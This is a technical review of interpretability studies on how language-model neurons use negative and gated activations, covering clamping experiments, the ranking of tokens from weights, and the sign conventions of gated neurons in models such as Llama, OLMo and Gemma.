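One such neuron is neuron 5176 in the second MLP layer of Pythia 1.4B. Kong and colleagues grouped 2,000 random tokens into 1,000 pairs and picked the ten pairs that the neuron separated most, relative to the distance between their inputs. Most of these pairs involved grammatical words. In one, the neuron gave the preposition "for" a very different pre-activation from the determiner "the".

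In eight of the ten pairs, the neuron's pre-activation was negative for both tokens, but much further below zero for one than for the other. Labeling the neuron on or off by sign gives both tokens in these pairs the same label, so its firing rate can't distinguish them.

GELU preserves some differences between negative pre-activations. If two tokens have pre-activations of −0.8 and −4, the outputs are about −0.17 and −0.0001, which still distinguishes them. When both pre-activations are far below −0.752, where GELU is lowest, it removes most of the difference. Kong and colleagues report that an appreciable difference remains for the pairs they show. But they calculate mapping difficulty before GELU, so a high score alone doesn't guarantee that the difference remains afterward.

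How surprising the eight pairs are depends on how often the neuron is negative. If it were negative on 90% of tokens, 81% of random pairs would be negative on both sides. The right comparison would be the share of all 1,000 pairs that are negative on both sides. Results from training partly address this concern. Kong and colleagues took the 5% of neurons with the highest mapping difficulty in each layer of Pythia 1.4B and, for each neuron, examined the 100 pairs out of 1,000 that it separated most. In layer 2, pairs with two negative values were rare at the start of training but quickly became common, while pairs with two positive values stayed rare. In the finished model, at least 30% of the most separated pairs were negative on both sides in every layer except layer 1.

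In Llama 3.1 8B, such pairs were less common, and most of the widely separated pairs had one positive and one negative value, so an on/off label would distinguish their two tokens.

### Setting only the negative values to zero

To test whether models need these negative values, Kong and colleagues changed the pre-activation z of selected neurons to

z′ = max(z, 0)

This clamp sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a clamped neuron behaves like a ReLU neuron on the negative side. Ordinary zero ablation also removes a neuron's positive outputs, so it can't show whether the negative ones matter.

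With GELU, the clamp changes each activation very little. It raises the output by 0.004 when z is −3, by 0.046 when z is −0.1, and by at most 0.17, when z is near −0.752. The combined effect across neurons can still be substantial. In Pythia 1.4B, 5% of a layer is about 410 neurons. If the clamp raised each of their outputs by 0.17, and their output vectors had length 1 and were orthogonal, the residual stream would move by about 3.4.

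The clamp can change the activation more in a gated neuron, because a second weighted sum multiplies the output of SiLU. If the gate's pre-activation is −1.278, SiLU outputs −0.278, and a second sum of 4 makes the neuron's activation −1.11, which the clamp changes to 0. With the gate's pre-activation at −3 and the same second sum, the clamp still changes the activation by 0.57. The main experiments used three gated models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base, and clamped the gate.

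In each layer, Kong and colleagues clamped the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances, usually the top 1%. They compared the results with two controls. In one, they clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In the other, they clamped the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, adding more until perplexity rose as much as it had with the high-distance neurons. The second control matters because any damage that makes a model worse at predicting text might also make it worse at grammar.

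Clamping the top 2% of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, while Qwen required 5%. Clamping random neurons had a much smaller effect. When neurons were clamped starting from those with the lowest Wasserstein distances, it took roughly 35% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen to match the damage from clamping 1% of Wasserstein neurons.

### Grammar and other tasks

Kong and colleagues tested grammar with BLiMP and TSE, two collections of sentence pairs that differ in one respect, such as "the authors laugh" and "the authors laughs". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs and covers many kinds of grammatical rule. TSE has about 350,000 pairs but covers only subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context.

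The unchanged models scored 81 to 83% on BLiMP and 84 to 85% on TSE. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column averages eight tests of science knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

| Model | Clamped neurons | BLiMP | TSE | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wasserstein, 1% | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lowest distance, 40% | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
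| Mistral 7B | Wasserstein, 1% | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Lowest distance, 50% | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Wasserstein, 1% | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Lowest distance, 20% | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowered TSE accuracy to about 55%, close to guessing. The perplexity-matched control left grammar accuracy almost unchanged but did more harm on the other tests, adding about 11 points of error in Llama, compared with about 4 for the Wasserstein neurons. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, because each intervention mainly damages what the other spares. Clamping a random 1% of neurons changed almost nothing on either kind of test.

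The double dissociation doesn't hold in Qwen. As Kong and colleagues acknowledge, clamping the Wasserstein neurons there did more damage than the control on the grammar tests and slightly more on the other tests too, though the damage was still greatest on grammar.

The effect on grammar is also uneven. BLiMP scores fell by at most 5.4 points, while TSE scores fell by up to 30. Since TSE covers only three kinds of rule, failing on one can lower the total sharply. The results therefore show that the models need these neurons' negative values for certain constructions, not that they need them for syntax in general.

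In Llama, clamping the Wasserstein neurons raised the loss more than the perplexity-matched control did on determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs, but not on nouns, main verbs or adjectives. When Kong and colleagues clamped four of Llama's layers at a time, the early layers mattered most. Clamping only the first four raised the error on words such as "ever" by 20%.

### What the model loses when negative values disappear

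If a neuron outputs −0.15 on most tokens, clamping its negative outputs to zero removes a nearly constant contribution to the residual stream, which later layers may have adapted to during training. The clamp also removes any differences among those negative outputs. Only an effect from removing these differences would show that negative values distinguish one token from another.

Replacing each negative output with the neuron's average negative output, instead of zero, would distinguish these two explanations. This would keep the neuron's average negative contribution but remove the differences among its negative values. If grammar still suffered, the model would depend on those differences. If grammar recovered, the model would mainly depend on the neuron being somewhat negative, and treating all negative values as a single off state would lose little.

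Kong and colleagues instead reversed the sign of each negative output, so that −0.15 becomes +0.15. With the top 2% of neurons, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. They conclude that the sign carries essential information. The sign does matter here, but the reversal also moves each output twice as far as the clamp does, so it should cause some extra damage. It also reverses the constant push, so it doesn't separate the two explanations either.

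Another possibility is that Wasserstein neurons have larger negative outputs or longer output vectors than other neurons. The perplexity-matched control equalises the overall damage but not how much each neuron contributes to it. A useful additional control would be ordinary neurons whose negative outputs add equally long vectors to the residual stream.

Pythia's neurons are ungated, so no second factor complicates the evidence. Kong and colleagues clamped the same 5% of neurons in Pythia 1.4B at different points in training. The damage to grammar grew as the neurons' pre-activations became less normally distributed, while the damage from the two controls had little or no such relationship. Since clamping can change each GELU output by at most 0.17, the model must depend on many small negative outputs together.

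Kong and colleagues are more cautious about a related result in Llama, which they treat as suggestive. The clamp did more damage to layers with more pairs in which both values were negative. But it sets both values in such a pair to zero, whereas it leaves a positive and a negative value distinct. The correlation could therefore come from the design of the intervention.

None of this makes the positive outputs unimportant. Zeroing the positive pre-activations of Wasserstein neurons did more damage than zeroing the negative ones.

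### When a rule lowers the activation

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how often a trained model's pre-activations fall below −0.752, where GELU decreases. He trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, except that it has no biases and accepts longer inputs. Of 1.2 billion pre-activations, 63.3% were below −0.752. In a smaller sample from three training runs, the share was between 59.8% and 62.0%. The share would be 23% if the pre-activations followed a standard normal distribution.

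A rule can raise a neuron's pre-activation without making it positive, and the activation can then fall. Suppose the pre-activation is −3 when the rule is false and −0.8 when it is true. The activation falls from about −0.004 to −0.17, giving a mean activation difference of about −0.165. The neuron therefore looks less active when the rule holds, although it is much closer to turning on. A search for positive differences, like Maar's test on Othello-GPT, would discard the neuron.

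| Definition | Rule false (z = −3) | Rule true (z = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| On if the activation is above zero | off | off |
| On if the absolute activation is above 0.1 | off | on |
| Ranked by activation | higher | lower |
| Ranked by pre-activation | lower | higher |

The same rule can lower the activation in one context and raise it in another. Suppose a second condition adds 1.5 to the pre-activation z. When it holds, the rule raises z from −1.5 to 0.7 and the activation from −0.10 to 0.53. If the second condition is equally common whether or not the rule holds, the mean activation difference is negative when the second condition holds on fewer than about 21% of inputs and positive when it holds on more. The sign therefore depends on the data set, even though the rule always adds 2.2 to z.

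SiLU has the same problem, but its decreasing region starts lower, at −1.278. In the first example, its output falls from −0.142 to −0.248. ReLU outputs zero for both inputs, so the difference disappears, but its sign can't be misleading.

### How well weights predict activations

Oskin studied this region because he wanted to tell from a neuron's weights which tokens drive it. To test this, he placed each of 512 common tokens at the same position in a set of texts and averaged the vector that enters the MLP for each token. He multiplied this average by the neuron's input weights to predict how strongly the token drives the neuron. He then measured the neuron's average activation for each token in a separate set of texts.

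Both procedures rank the tokens. Oskin takes the top K from each ranking and calculates the share they have in common, o. Two random lists would share K/512 of their tokens on average, so he corrects for chance:

agreement = (o − K/512) / (1 − K/512)

A score of 100% means the lists contain the same tokens, and 0% means they overlap only as much as expected by chance. For the GELU model, agreement was 58.9% for the top 8 tokens but −9.5% for the top 256, where the lists shared about 116 tokens, fewer than the 128 expected by chance.

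A made-up example with eight tokens shows how agreement can fall below chance:

| Token | Pre-activation | GELU activation | Rank by pre-activation | Rank by activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.954 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.346 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.154 | 3 | 7 |
| D | −1 | −0.159 | 4 | 8 |
| E | −1.5 | −0.100 | 5 | 6 |
| F | −2 | −0.046 | 6 | 5 |
| G | −3 | −0.004 | 7 | 4 |
| H | −4 | −0.0001 | 8 | 3 |

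The top two tokens, A and B, are the same in both rankings. The ranking by activation then continues with H and G, the tokens that turn the neuron off most strongly. The two top-five lists share no other tokens, whereas two random lists of five would share about three.

Methods that select the inputs with the highest activations, such as the arithmetic matching test of Nikankin and colleagues, can also select inputs with very negative pre-activations. For the pattern "the first operand is even", that test takes the top half of the prompts. If a GELU neuron is positive on only a fifth of all prompts, the other prompts selected have outputs just below zero, and many of them may have very negative pre-activations. Ranking by pre-activation would avoid the problem in ungated models.

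To see how much GELU contributed to the disagreement, Oskin kept the recorded pre-activations and changed only the function he applied to them before averaging. He predicted the ranking from average pre-activations. With GELU, agreement was 67% for the top 8 tokens and 55% for the top 32. With sigmoid or softplus, a smooth function that always increases, agreement was 96–99% for both groups of tokens.

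### Oskin's caution about cause

Changing the activation function after training shows that GELU scrambles the ranking of these particular pre-activations. Oskin warns that this result doesn't predict what would happen in a model trained with another function, because training would produce different pre-activations. He therefore trained a sigmoid model and a softplus model and repeated the original test. With 512 candidate tokens, agreement rose from 78.0% for the top 8 to 82.4% for the top 256 in the sigmoid model, and from 80.0% to 82.4% in the softplus model. Both predicted text about as well as the GELU model.

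Unlike the GELU model, these models also pass the values their attention heads copy through a sigmoid. The ReLU model also uses this sigmoid, which makes it a useful comparison. The next table uses 256 candidate tokens.

| Activation function | Top 8 | Top 16 | Top 32 | Top 64 | Top 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 59.8% | 53.1% | 43.5% | 27.9% | −11.6% |
| ReLU | 51.3% | 46.5% | 38.8% | 28.2% | 13.9% |
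| Sigmoid | 74.3% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 68.0% |

ReLU never reverses the order of two inputs, yet agreement falls almost as fast as with GELU up to the top 64. This is probably because ReLU gives every negative pre-activation the same output, so the ranking of tokens that rarely turn the neuron on depends on a few texts. GELU also compresses very negative pre-activations into a narrow range near zero. Reversal may therefore explain only part of the decline with GELU. It better explains the fall below chance, which happened only with GELU.

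### An off state that pushes the other way

Another of Oskin's experiments shows that a slightly negative off state can affect a model's predictions. He edited an unused neuron so that it would respond to one token, such as "cat", and promote another, such as "blue". An edit succeeded if it put the second token in the model's top ten predictions where the first occurred, did not promote it elsewhere, and raised the model's overall loss by less than 10%.

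Oskin also subtracted a threshold from the neuron's pre-activation so that the neuron would be off when the first token was absent. In those cases, the GELU neuron's average activation was −0.031, which made the second token slightly less likely. Sigmoid, softplus and ReLU can't produce negative outputs, so any remaining activation made the second token slightly more likely everywhere. With the threshold, 75% of attempts succeeded in the GELU model, compared with only 1 to 8% in the other three.

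When Oskin used other neurons to cancel the small negative output that remained, the success rate in the GELU model fell from 75% to 67%, so that output had been helping. The test favours GELU in one respect, because it penalises raising the promoted token's probability elsewhere but not lowering it. The result shows that an average activation of −0.031 can change the outcome, but not that neurons acquire such a role in training, since Oskin built this neuron himself.

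### Calling a negative neuron "off"

Calling a GELU neuron off means that its activation is below zero, and the two studies give reasons not to infer more than that. An off neuron may still push the residual stream in the opposite direction from when it is on, and its output may differ between two tokens for which it is off. When its pre-activation is below −0.752, a more negative activation also means that the neuron is closer to turning on.

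Another result from Oskin seems to count against the importance of negative outputs. He identified the components (single neurons or single channels of attention heads) that contribute most to a prediction. Of those he tested, none had a negative value in GPT-2, and only 4% did in his own GELU model.

The two findings are compatible because Oskin counts only what a component adds directly to the score of the predicted token. An early-layer neuron can also affect that score indirectly, by changing what later neurons receive. The clamp captures these indirect effects too, and in Llama it did the most damage in early layers. Negative outputs may therefore matter mostly as inputs to later layers. Testing this would require clamping early neurons in an ungated model and tracing which later neurons change.

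It is also unclear how far the problem extends beyond Wasserstein neurons. Clamping 1% of neurons at random had little effect, which suggests that treating a typical neuron's negative values as zero is often harmless. But clamping the 40% of Llama's neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances lowered scores on the other tests by over ten points, so small losses from ordinary neurons can add up. Oskin measured the share of pre-activations below −0.752 in one small architecture, so the share in other models is uncertain.

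Neither study compared inputs where a fixed rule is true with inputs where it is false. For a GELU neuron, that comparison could use three states instead of two: positive, clearly negative and close to zero. With an activation cutoff of −0.05, "clearly negative" covers pre-activations from about −1.95 to −0.11. In the example where a rule raises z from −3 to −0.8, the neuron is close to zero whenever the rule is false and clearly negative whenever it is true. The three-state reading therefore matches the rule perfectly, even though the neuron's firing rate is 0% in both classes.

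## Gated neurons, whose sign is a product of two signs

In GPT-2 and Pythia, a neuron's activation is positive exactly when its pre-activation is positive. This doesn't hold in Llama, Gemma, OLMo and many other recent models, because their neurons are gated. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input, applies SiLU or GELU to one, and multiplies the result by the other. A positive activation can therefore come from two positive factors or from two negative ones.

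### Four combinations of signs

Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe the calculation one neuron at a time. In slightly different notation, the activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u

Here g is the gate, the weighted sum that goes through the nonlinearity, and u is the second weighted sum. The neuron multiplies its output vector by a and adds the result to the residual stream. Llama and OLMo use SiLU as the nonlinearity, and Gemma uses GELU.

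| Gate g | Second sum u | Activation with SiLU | Activation with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | 5.86 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | −5.86 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | −0.48 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

When the gate is positive, the activation has the same sign as u. A negative gate reverses the sign and usually makes the activation much smaller, because SiLU never goes below −0.28 and GELU never below −0.17. With a negative gate, a SiLU neuron's activation reaches 1 only if u is about −3.6 or lower.

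Saved activations don't show which combination of signs produced them. With SiLU, an activation of 0.81 can come from g = −1 and u = −3, or from g = 0.5 and u = 2.6.

### Why GELU's minimum proves nothing here

The proof behind Maar's 0.17 threshold relies on a lowest possible activation, which gated neurons lack. When the gate input is 2, a GELU-gated neuron outputs 1.95u, which has no lower bound because u has none. If such a neuron averages −1 when a rule is true and −3 when it is false, the mean activation difference is 2, almost 12 times the threshold, even though both averages are negative.

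Using the lowest activation in the data instead rarely helps. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded the range of every neuron. Neuron 31.9634 (neuron 9634 of layer 31, the last layer) ranged from −5.12 to 3.48, so only a difference above 5.12 would prove that its rule-active average is positive. Since that average can't exceed 3.48, the rule-inactive average would have to be below −1.64. Few rules are likely to produce such a large difference, and the proof would hold only for the recorded tokens.

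A study that records only the gate's output, SiLU(g), can still use SiLU's cutoff of 0.28. However, the cutoff doesn't show the sign of the activation, which also depends on u.

### Three definitions of "on"

Researchers can call a gated neuron on when its gate is positive, when its activation is positive, or when its activation is far from zero in either direction. The table uses SiLU and an illustrative cutoff of 1 for the last definition.

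| g | u | Activation | Positive gate | Positive activation | Absolute activation above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | on | on | on |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | on | off | on |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | on | on | off |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | off | off | off |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | off | on | off |

For the input with g = 2 and u = −3, the neuron's contribution to the residual stream is as large as in the first row, but the neuron counts as off if "on" means a positive activation.

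In their 2024 study of language-specific neurons, Tang and others count how often an activation is above zero. They appear to mean the gate's output before it is multiplied by u, so their firing rate would be the share of tokens with a positive gate. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026), a different group, Tang, Kim and colleagues, trained models to report the activations of their own neurons. They also recorded only SiLU(g), which they describe as the neuron's activation level, but they used its value without converting it to on or off.

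Leaving out u could matter for Tang and colleagues' experiment. To test whether a model's report depends on the neuron, they overwrite the gate's output and check whether the report changes accordingly. But the new value is multiplied by u before it reaches the rest of the model. When u is close to zero, even a large change to the gate's output hardly changes the residual stream that later layers read.

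Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, use the sign of the whole product. They call this product the "MLP gate activation". Readers could easily take that name to mean SiLU(g), so they need to check the formula in each paper.

For each token, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, keep the k neurons in a layer with the largest absolute activations, with k between 32 and 128, and treat the others as off. They rank neurons because no single cutoff suits every layer. In the Qwen 3 models, the smallest activation in the top k grows about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones. Lin, Lin and colleagues similarly ranked speech neurons by absolute value, but Shabalin and Piotrowski then separate the positive activations from the negative ones.

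A study that saves both g and u can apply all three definitions afterwards.

### A sign that depends on how the weights are written

The definition based on a positive activation has a problem for gated neurons that it doesn't have for ungated GELU neurons. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, reversing the signs of both the second set of input weights and the output weights leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. Every u and every activation changes sign, but the output weights do too, so the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream.

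Neuron 31.9634 is an example of how much the reversal can change a firing rate. In GLUScope, its gate is positive and u is negative on 67.7% of tokens, and both are negative on 17.34%. On the remaining 15% or so, u is positive and the gate can have either sign. The activation is therefore positive on between 17% and 32% of tokens. After the reversal, it would be positive on between 68% and 83%, although the model would make the same predictions.

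The mean activation difference also changes sign, so a search that keeps only positive differences would find the neuron with one choice of signs and miss it with the other. Scoring both directions solves this, as does using the output weights to fix the signs, for instance so that a positive activation always promotes a particular token. The gate has no such ambiguity, because SiLU(−g) is not −SiLU(g).

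### Classifying neurons by their weights

What a neuron does with each combination of signs depends on its three weight vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify neurons by the cosine similarities between these vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. They treat values between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly zero.

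| Second input weights compared with output weights | Gate weights similar or opposite to output weights | Gate weights unrelated to output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | proportional change | orthogonal output |

Reversing the signs of both the second input weights and the output weights leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, but it flips the sign of the similarity between the gate weights and the output weights. Only the size of that similarity therefore matters.

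An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron removes some of it. In the conditional versions, the gate detects a different direction. Consider a conditional enrichment neuron with gate weights (1, 0), second input weights (0, 1) and output weights (0, 1). On the input (2, 1), the gate is 2 and u is 1, so the neuron adds (0, 1.76). On (2, −1), it adds (0, −1.76). In both cases, it increases the magnitude of the second entry. On (−1, 1), the gate is negative and the neuron adds (0, −0.27), which slightly reduces the magnitude of the second entry.

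Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to 12 models. In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons fall outside the orthogonal-output class, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Across all 12 models, the median similarity between second input weights and output weights is positive in the earlier layers and negative in the final layers, so late layers tend towards depletion.

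The cutoff of 0.5 is a fairly loose test of whether two vectors mean the same thing, because it allows angles of up to 60 degrees between them. But it is far above chance, since two random vectors with 4,096 entries seldom have a similarity above 0.05. The classes therefore reflect real structure in the weights, though Gerstner and Schütze had not yet used ablation to test what each class does for the model.

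In most neurons, the gate weights and second input weights are close to right angles. Gerstner and Schütze found several cases in which the two still detect the same thing, and they call this double checking. With gate weights (1, 0) and second input weights (0, 1), both weighted sums rise for inputs along (1, 1). The neuron is strongly positive only if both input entries are positive, so it is more selective than a neuron that depends on one entry. Neuron 28.9766 in OLMo-7B promotes "well" when both sums indicate that "well" is a likely next word. In their sample, its largest activation was on an "Oh" that was followed by "well".

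If the two weight vectors were identical, the activation would be g·SiLU(g), which is never negative. At g = −2.2 it is about 0.48. A researcher who defines "on" as a positive activation would conclude that this neuron is practically always on.

### The neuron for "again"

Neuron 31.9634 is the clearest case in which a study of only the largest activations would have missed something. Gerstner and Schütze describe it in both papers, but the papers give opposite signs for its second input weights and output weights. The signs here follow GLUScope. The neuron's output weights point towards "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Both sets of input weights point away from "again".

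g and u have the same sign on at most 32% of tokens, although Gerstner and Schütze expected them to match most of the time because the two sets of weights are similar. The 2025 paper reports an absolute cosine similarity of 0.7164, which would give matching signs on about 75% of tokens if inputs were spread evenly in all directions. Weights alone can therefore give a badly wrong idea of how often each sign combination occurs.

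| Gate | u | Effect on "again" | What Gerstner and Schütze found |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | less likely | the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| negative | negative | more likely | "again" is often the next word or a plausible one |
| positive | positive | more likely | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | less likely | no clear pattern |

The most common combination, a positive gate with a negative u, may help the model choose "meanwhile" or "instead" over the related word "again". When both sums are negative, the neuron supports "again", for example after "once". These activations never exceed 1.58, less than half the neuron's maximum, and none would appear in a list of its strongest positive activations.

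The useful state here depends on a negative gate. SiLU(g) is never below −0.28, so when the gate is negative, an activation of 1.58 requires a u of about −5.7 or lower. Setting negative gate values to zero, as Kong and colleagues did with other neurons, would remove this state. Labeling the neuron by its gate would mark it as off in the contexts where it promotes "again".

The neuron is in the last layer, so its output vector directly affects the next-word scores, and the direction of its effect is fairly clear. The size of the effect is less certain because neither paper reports an ablation of this neuron. The descriptions are also based on the 16 strongest examples of each kind. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that they picked neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers.

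They also found that in OLMo, the more similar a neuron's second input weights are to its output weights, the less often its gate tends to be positive. Enrichment neurons therefore tend to have a positive gate less often than depletion neurons. You couldn't see this difference from the sign of the activation alone.

### Two tails and two on-states

Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the activations of neuron 4865 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The histogram has a sharp peak at zero and a long tail on each side. In a plot of g against u, most of the activations have a positive gate, and positive and negative values of u are equally common. The activations in the two tails therefore differ mainly in the sign of u.

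Multiplying two unrelated numbers tends to produce a histogram of the same shape, so the shape isn't evidence that the neuron detects anything. If both numbers follow a standard normal distribution, their product is more than three standard deviations from zero about 2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a normal variable. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that negative gates are uncommon in most neurons, but they show the joint distribution for only this one. Strong activations must nearly always have a positive gate, because with GELU, an activation of 3 with a negative gate would need a u below about −17.

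Their argument for treating the tails as separate on-states comes from the weights. When g is large, the activation is roughly g·u. A small change in the input then changes the activation by

u × (change in g) + g × (change in u)

If g and u are equally large and both positive, the activation rises fastest when the input moves along the sum of the gate weights and the second input weights. If u is negative instead, the activation falls fastest along the gate weights minus the second input weights. These two directions are at right angles when the weight vectors have equal length, so the two tails can correspond to unrelated features.

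For example, with gate weights (1, 0) and second input weights (0, 1), the input (2, 2) gives an activation of 3.52 and (2, −2) gives −3.52. The neuron responds equally strongly to both, but it adds its output vector for the first input and subtracts it for the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the weight directions on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, using only large activations. The average directions roughly matched this prediction.

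In one of the OLMo case studies, the gate of neuron 30.10972 is positive when the model isn't yet predicting "when". The neuron then promotes "when" if words related to time are likely (u is negative) and suppresses it further if they aren't (u is positive). Calling only one of these states "on" would leave out the neuron's other effect.

Further evidence comes from transcoders, the sparse substitutes for MLPs that Zhang used on Othello. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found many features whose input and output weights closely match those of a single neuron. These features account for about half of all feature activations in late layers. In a large transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, a matched neuron typically had two such features, one for each sign.

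This shows that the transcoder reproduces both tails, but not that the tails have different meanings. This transcoder's features can't have negative activations, so it would need two features to copy a neuron with two tails, whatever the tails mean.

In a separate, more direct test of meaning, a language model saw ten text excerpts for each of two features and had to decide which feature an additional excerpt belonged to. Neurons split by sign did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. A neuron's strongest positive or negative activations may therefore have one clear meaning while its weaker ones mix several.

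A neuron's positive and negative on-states can also cancel in an average. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on half of the inputs where a rule is true, −4 on the other half, and 0 whenever the rule is false. Its mean activation is zero for both classes, although its absolute activation separates them perfectly. Averaging positive and negative activations separately avoids this. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this when searching for neurons that detect concepts in text, and the best neurons matched or beat transcoder features in every model on a set of 113 classification tasks.

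Ablation should also treat the two states separately, by zeroing only the positive activations in one run and only the negative ones in another.

### Reading concepts from the signs

The sign of a gated activation carries information even without its size. In June 2026, Nalagatla and colleagues tested this with 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and terms from physics. They gave the model one vocabulary token at a time, without other text, and recorded whether each neuron's activation was positive.

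For each neuron and concept, let p₁ be the share of the concept's tokens with a positive activation and p₀ the share among other tokens. The neuron's score is

(1 + |p₁ − p₀|) / 2

A neuron that is positive on 90% of animal names and 30% of other tokens scores 0.80. A score of 0.50 means the sign is uninformative. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, reversing a neuron's signs doesn't change its score. Nalagatla and colleagues then took all neurons that scored at least 0.70 for a concept and rated each token by the share of them that had the expected sign.

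| Model | Neurons in the layer | Score of the best neuron | ROC area for the combined neurons | Concepts that beat the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 9,216 | 0.819 | 0.990 | 175 of 175 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 0.818 | 0.976 | 174 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 14,336 | 0.861 | 0.994 | 171 of 171 |
| Qwen3 32B | 25,600 | 0.787 | 0.973 | 165 of 175 |

To guard against chance matches, Nalagatla and colleagues also ran the procedure on random sets of tokens (the null in the last column) and required each real concept to do better. With 50 random tokens and 10,240 unrelated neurons, each positive half the time, the best neuron would score about 0.64 by chance. None of their random sets produced a usable group of neurons.

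The comparison is fair only if the random sets are as small as the real ones. Nalagatla and colleagues list 50 example tokens per concept, but in another experiment on Gemma they count a median of 11 that the model treats as single tokens. With 11 tokens, about 120 of the 10,240 unrelated neurons would score above 0.70 by chance. If many concepts in the neuron test had so few examples, random sets of 50 would have underestimated the scores expected by chance. In the residual stream, the method also worked on example tokens held back from the selection, with an average ROC area of 0.990. Repeating that check on neurons would show whether their high scores are more than chance.

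Even if the result holds, it describes patterns across many neurons and gives little information about when any one neuron is on. A negative sign can come from a positive gate g with a negative u, which is often a strong state, or from a negative g with a positive u, which is usually a weak one. Scoring the signs of g and u separately would show which factor carries the information.

Nalagatla and colleagues call the neuron measurements correlational and say they haven't shown that these neurons write the concepts into the residual stream. They did test causation in the residual stream, where reversing the signs associated with a concept usually lowered the scores of its words. The corresponding test for neurons would be to reverse the signs of the selected activations while keeping their sizes, and compare the effect with that of reversing equally large activations in randomly chosen neurons.
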